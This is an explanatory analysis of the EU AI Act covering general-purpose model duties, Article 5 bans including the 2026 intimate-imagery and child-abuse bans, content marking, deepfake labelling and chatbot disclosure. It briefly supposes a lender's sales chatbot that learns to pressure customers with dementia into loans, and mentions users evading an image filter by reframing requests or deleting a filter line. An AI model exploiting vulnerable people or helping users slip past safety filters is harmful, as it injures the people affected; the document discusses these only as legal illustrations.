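The duties in Chapter V apply only when a provider places a model on the EU market, so even this chapter does not regulate technology as such. Models still in research or development are exempt. A laboratory could therefore train a model with 10^26 operations, study it for a year and delete it without having to publish a summary of its training content.

"Placing on the market" covers offering a model through downloads, cloud services or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. According to the European Commission, it also covers a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that doesn't release its best model but uses it to write the software it sells might therefore have duties for that model, while a developer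 that uses it only for experiments would not.

The requirement of generality excludes specialized models, including some that could be dangerous. ESM3, for example, is a model from the American company EvolutionaryScale that generates proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports that its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 operations to train. The developers used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein very different from any known natural one. The same capability could in principle help someone design a toxin, and the developers removed data on viruses and toxins before training the version they released openly.

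ESM3's training compute is ten times the figure in the guidelines, but the model produces protein sequences and structures, not language, images or video. Designing proteins is also probably too narrow to count as a wide range of distinct tasks, like forecasting the weather. If so, the Commission couldn't designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk however dangerous it proved to be, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. A chatbot model trained with a fifth of ESM3's compute would have to meet the duties in Article 53, even if it had no particular capability in biology.

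## Bans and disclosure duties that depend on what a system does

Unlike Chapter V, the bans in Article 5 and the disclosure duties in Article 50 apply to both narrow and general AI. The criteria for which systems are covered vary from rule to rule.

### The eight original bans

Eight bans have applied since February 2025. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), they appear as bans on practices that manipulate, exploit, control or spy on people. The wording of Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes online, shows that their triggers differ:

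| Ban | Decisive words | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception | "with the objective, or the effect" | Aim or result |
| Harmful exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation | "with the objective, or the effect" | Aim or result |
| Social scoring | "with the social score leading to" | How people are treated because of the score |
| Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality | "for this specific purpose" | Purpose |
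| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | "for this specific purpose" | Purpose and method of collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | "for this specific purpose" | Purpose and setting |
| Inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | "for this specific purpose" | Purpose and trait |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public places | "for the purposes of law enforcement" | Use for policing |

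The words "for this specific purpose" limit what the Act forbids providers to do. Suppose a company sells software that infers emotions from people's faces. Unless the reasons are medical or safety-related, an employer that uses it on staff during meetings breaks the law, and so does a provider that sells it for that purpose. A game studio may use the same software on its players. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the studio would have to tell players that it is using the software, perhaps in a pop-up before the game starts, and the software would count as high-risk.

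The bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on a system's actual behaviour and its consequences, and don't require a bad purpose. If a lender trains a sales chatbot only to raise revenue, the chatbot might learn to press customers with dementia into loans they can't repay. Even if the lender never intended this, the ban would probably apply, because it covers systems that exploit a disability in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that is capable of this but doesn't do it would not infringe the ban.

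Whether the Act bans social scoring also depends on the consequences of the score. A city could score residents on whether they return library books and use the score to limit how many they borrow. If it used the score to refuse them housing, it would be punishing them in an unrelated part of life, which the Act forbids.

Nobody has yet tested these distinctions in a public case. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

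### Banning a practice and banning a technique

Facial recognition software measures how similar two faces are. Article 5 leaves this software on sale but forbids some uses of it, whereas a ban on the technique would take the software off the market.

Article 5 bans police from running facial recognition on live cameras in a public square to pick out anyone on a list of shoplifters, but it doesn't cover a phone that uses the same kind of software to recognise its owner and unlock. Police may use live facial recognition in public to find an abducted child, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate someone suspected of certain serious crimes, but only if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete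 the results.

A supermarket that runs live facial recognition to spot shoplifters for its own security staff doesn't infringe this ban, because it isn't using the system for law enforcement. Data protection law may still prohibit this. The company that built the system doesn't infringe the ban either, whoever the customer is, because the ban covers only "use". This is probably the rule that best fits the claim that the Act regulates uses.

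The ban on scraping is closer to a rule about technique, since it concerns how somebody collects data. It would not apply to a company that built an identical database from photographs it had licensed.

Banning a practice has the drawback of leaving the equipment in place. A city could install cameras to look for missing children, then put them to an illegal use by changing only the list of faces. The Act therefore relies on approval for each use, notification of the authorities and annual reports, none of which would be necessary if the cameras couldn't recognise faces.

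### The bans added in 2026

Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for lawful activities such as investigating crimes and testing whether a system complies with the ban.

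Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, spoke of systems "designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people", according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. The bans cover those systems, but they also cover some that nobody designed for the purpose. Under the new Article 5(1a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not market or put into service a system that produces the forbidden material in either of these cases:

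- Producing it is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A deployer infringes the bans only if it uses a system in order to produce the material.

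Suppose a company sells an image generator to advertising agencies. Users upload a photograph of a model and describe the clothes and background they need. If the generator has no safeguards, anyone can upload a picture of a colleague, ask for no clothes and get a realistic nude, time after time. The company then infringes the ban even though it sells the generator only for advertising. Forbidding such requests in the terms of service would hardly help, because users can ignore the terms, so they don't reliably prevent these images.

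The company could instead remove sexual images from the training data, train the generator to refuse such requests and check every picture with a filter before the user sees it. Under recital 12 of the Omnibus, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. If a user gets past the filter by describing the request as a medical illustration, the company doesn't automatically infringe the ban, but it must fix the weakness.

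The position of the generator's users depends on what they are trying to make:

| What the user does | Safeguards | User | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency makes shoe adverts | None | Complies | Infringes |
| An agency asks for a beach scene and gets a nude by accident | Adequate | Complies | Complies |
| A gossip site makes a nude of an actor without consent | None | Infringes | Infringes |
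| A gossip site tricks the filter to do the same | Adequate | Infringes | Complies, but must correct the weakness |
| A man undresses a neighbour's photograph at home | None | Not a deployer; criminal law may apply | Infringes |

The last row matters because much of this abuse is private, and the ban on use doesn't bind people who act for purely personal purposes. The new bans protect their victims only by forbidding providers to sell unsafe generators.

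### Technology, safeguards or foreseeable use

The rule on missing safeguards looks like regulation of technology, because it refers to a system's architecture and capabilities and the provider can't avoid it by rewriting its sales material. Under this rule, reasonably foreseeable misuse can make a system illegal to sell, even though such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk.

Against this reading, recital 12 states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. The article is consistent with that, because if two companies built generators on the same model, equally able to draw nudes, only the one that left out the safeguards would infringe the ban. Capability determines which providers need safeguards, since a program that can draw only weather maps needs none, but whether a provider infringes depends on how good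 its safeguards are.

The ban on intimate imagery also can't depend entirely on the technology, because it depends on consent. The same realistic nude of an actor is lawful if the actor explicitly agreed to it and unlawful if not, and nothing in the software determines whether the actor agreed. A provider whose generator is intended for intimate pictures of real people therefore needs a way to collect and prove their consent. Consent makes no difference to the ban on child sexual abuse material, so that ban depends much more on the output.

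The rule is probably best understood as a safety requirement for generators with a particular capability. Like a rule on brakes, it binds the manufacturer and changes the product. The requirement exists because of how people can be expected to use the generator, but the provider can violate it before anyone has misused the generator. To that extent, the Act regulates the technology as well as its uses.

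The European Union argues that its ban on intimate imagery interferes only narrowly with free expression and business. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes cartoons, as well as editing that changes neither the degree of nudity nor the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. Providers of generators meant for other purposes need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

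The rules are harder to apply to downloadable generators. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter is probably not a "significant technical modification", and the provider should have foreseen it. Retraining the generator on thousands of sexual images is more likely to count as one. Under recital 12, a provider's duties to address misuse after release depend partly on how it released the system, because a company can update its own website but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The bans apply to AI systems, so they may not cover a developer that publishes only a model's parameters until somebody builds a system around the model.

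The Commission's February 2025 guidelines don't answer these questions because they don't cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out.

### Marking what a system generates

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The mark might be a watermark hidden in an image's pixels or metadata attached to the file.

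Under the 2026 transparency guidelines, the duty to mark content applies only to systems "capable of generating or manipulating synthetic content", whether they have one narrow purpose or many. The provider of an advertising image generator has to mark its pictures, and so does the provider of an app that illustrates children's stories. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes of people for a personal Christmas card. That person does not have to label them, but the provider of the system still has to mark them.

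The exceptions to the marking duty depend mostly on what the system does to the content. Correcting grammar is exempt as standard editing, but summarising a text is not. Removing red-eye from a photograph is also exempt, but removing a person is not if it changes what the picture means. If one system does both kinds of photo editing, the provider has to mark only the pictures that the system substantially changes.

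A few exemptions still depend on purpose. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The European Commission also exempts some strictly technical output that only a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see. It excludes computer code too, although code is text, because code is written for machines to run.

Article 50 doesn't apply directly to general-purpose models. Their developers can build marking into a model to help the companies that use it, but the provider of the finished system is still responsible for the marking.

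### Labelling deepfakes

The deployer, not the provider, must disclose a deepfake. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

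Suppose an agency uses the generator for a car advert. The provider marks every picture the generator creates. If the agency puts a photograph of the real car in front of an invented mountain road, it normally doesn't have to add a label, because the background doesn't mislead anyone about the car. If the agency generates a picture of the car that makes the paintwork look better than it is, the European Commission would treat the picture as a deepfake, and the agency would have to label it even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. A car maker that commissioned the advert and left decisions about AI to the agency would not be a deployer, so it would not have to label the picture.

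This duty depends on the content and the context. The same realistic face might need a label in a news report but not where the audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. For deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a deployer can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The disclosure duty depends more on purpose when the content is text. A deployer must disclose that text is AI-generated if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that publishes an unreviewed AI article about an election has to disclose this, but a shop that publishes AI-written descriptions of its lamps normally doesn't.

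### Chatbots, agents and the dates

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly" with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission applies this duty to AI agents that can interact with people while carrying out a task, even though the word "intended" suggests a purpose test. If a provider can't tell whether its agent will write to a person or to another machine, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. An agent sold for booking restaurant tables would have to identify itself to the waiter who answers the phone.

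These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the extra time for marking output from older systems ended on 2 December. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before August. But they do have to label a text on a matter of public interest that was generated in July and published in September, unless the exception for human review applies.

The Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July. It wrote in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission now offers the translations and refers to the guidelines as adopted on its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The guidelines are not binding, but the duties in Article 50 are. Companies that ignore those duties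 risk fines up to the same limits as under Chapter V, except that the lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized companies.
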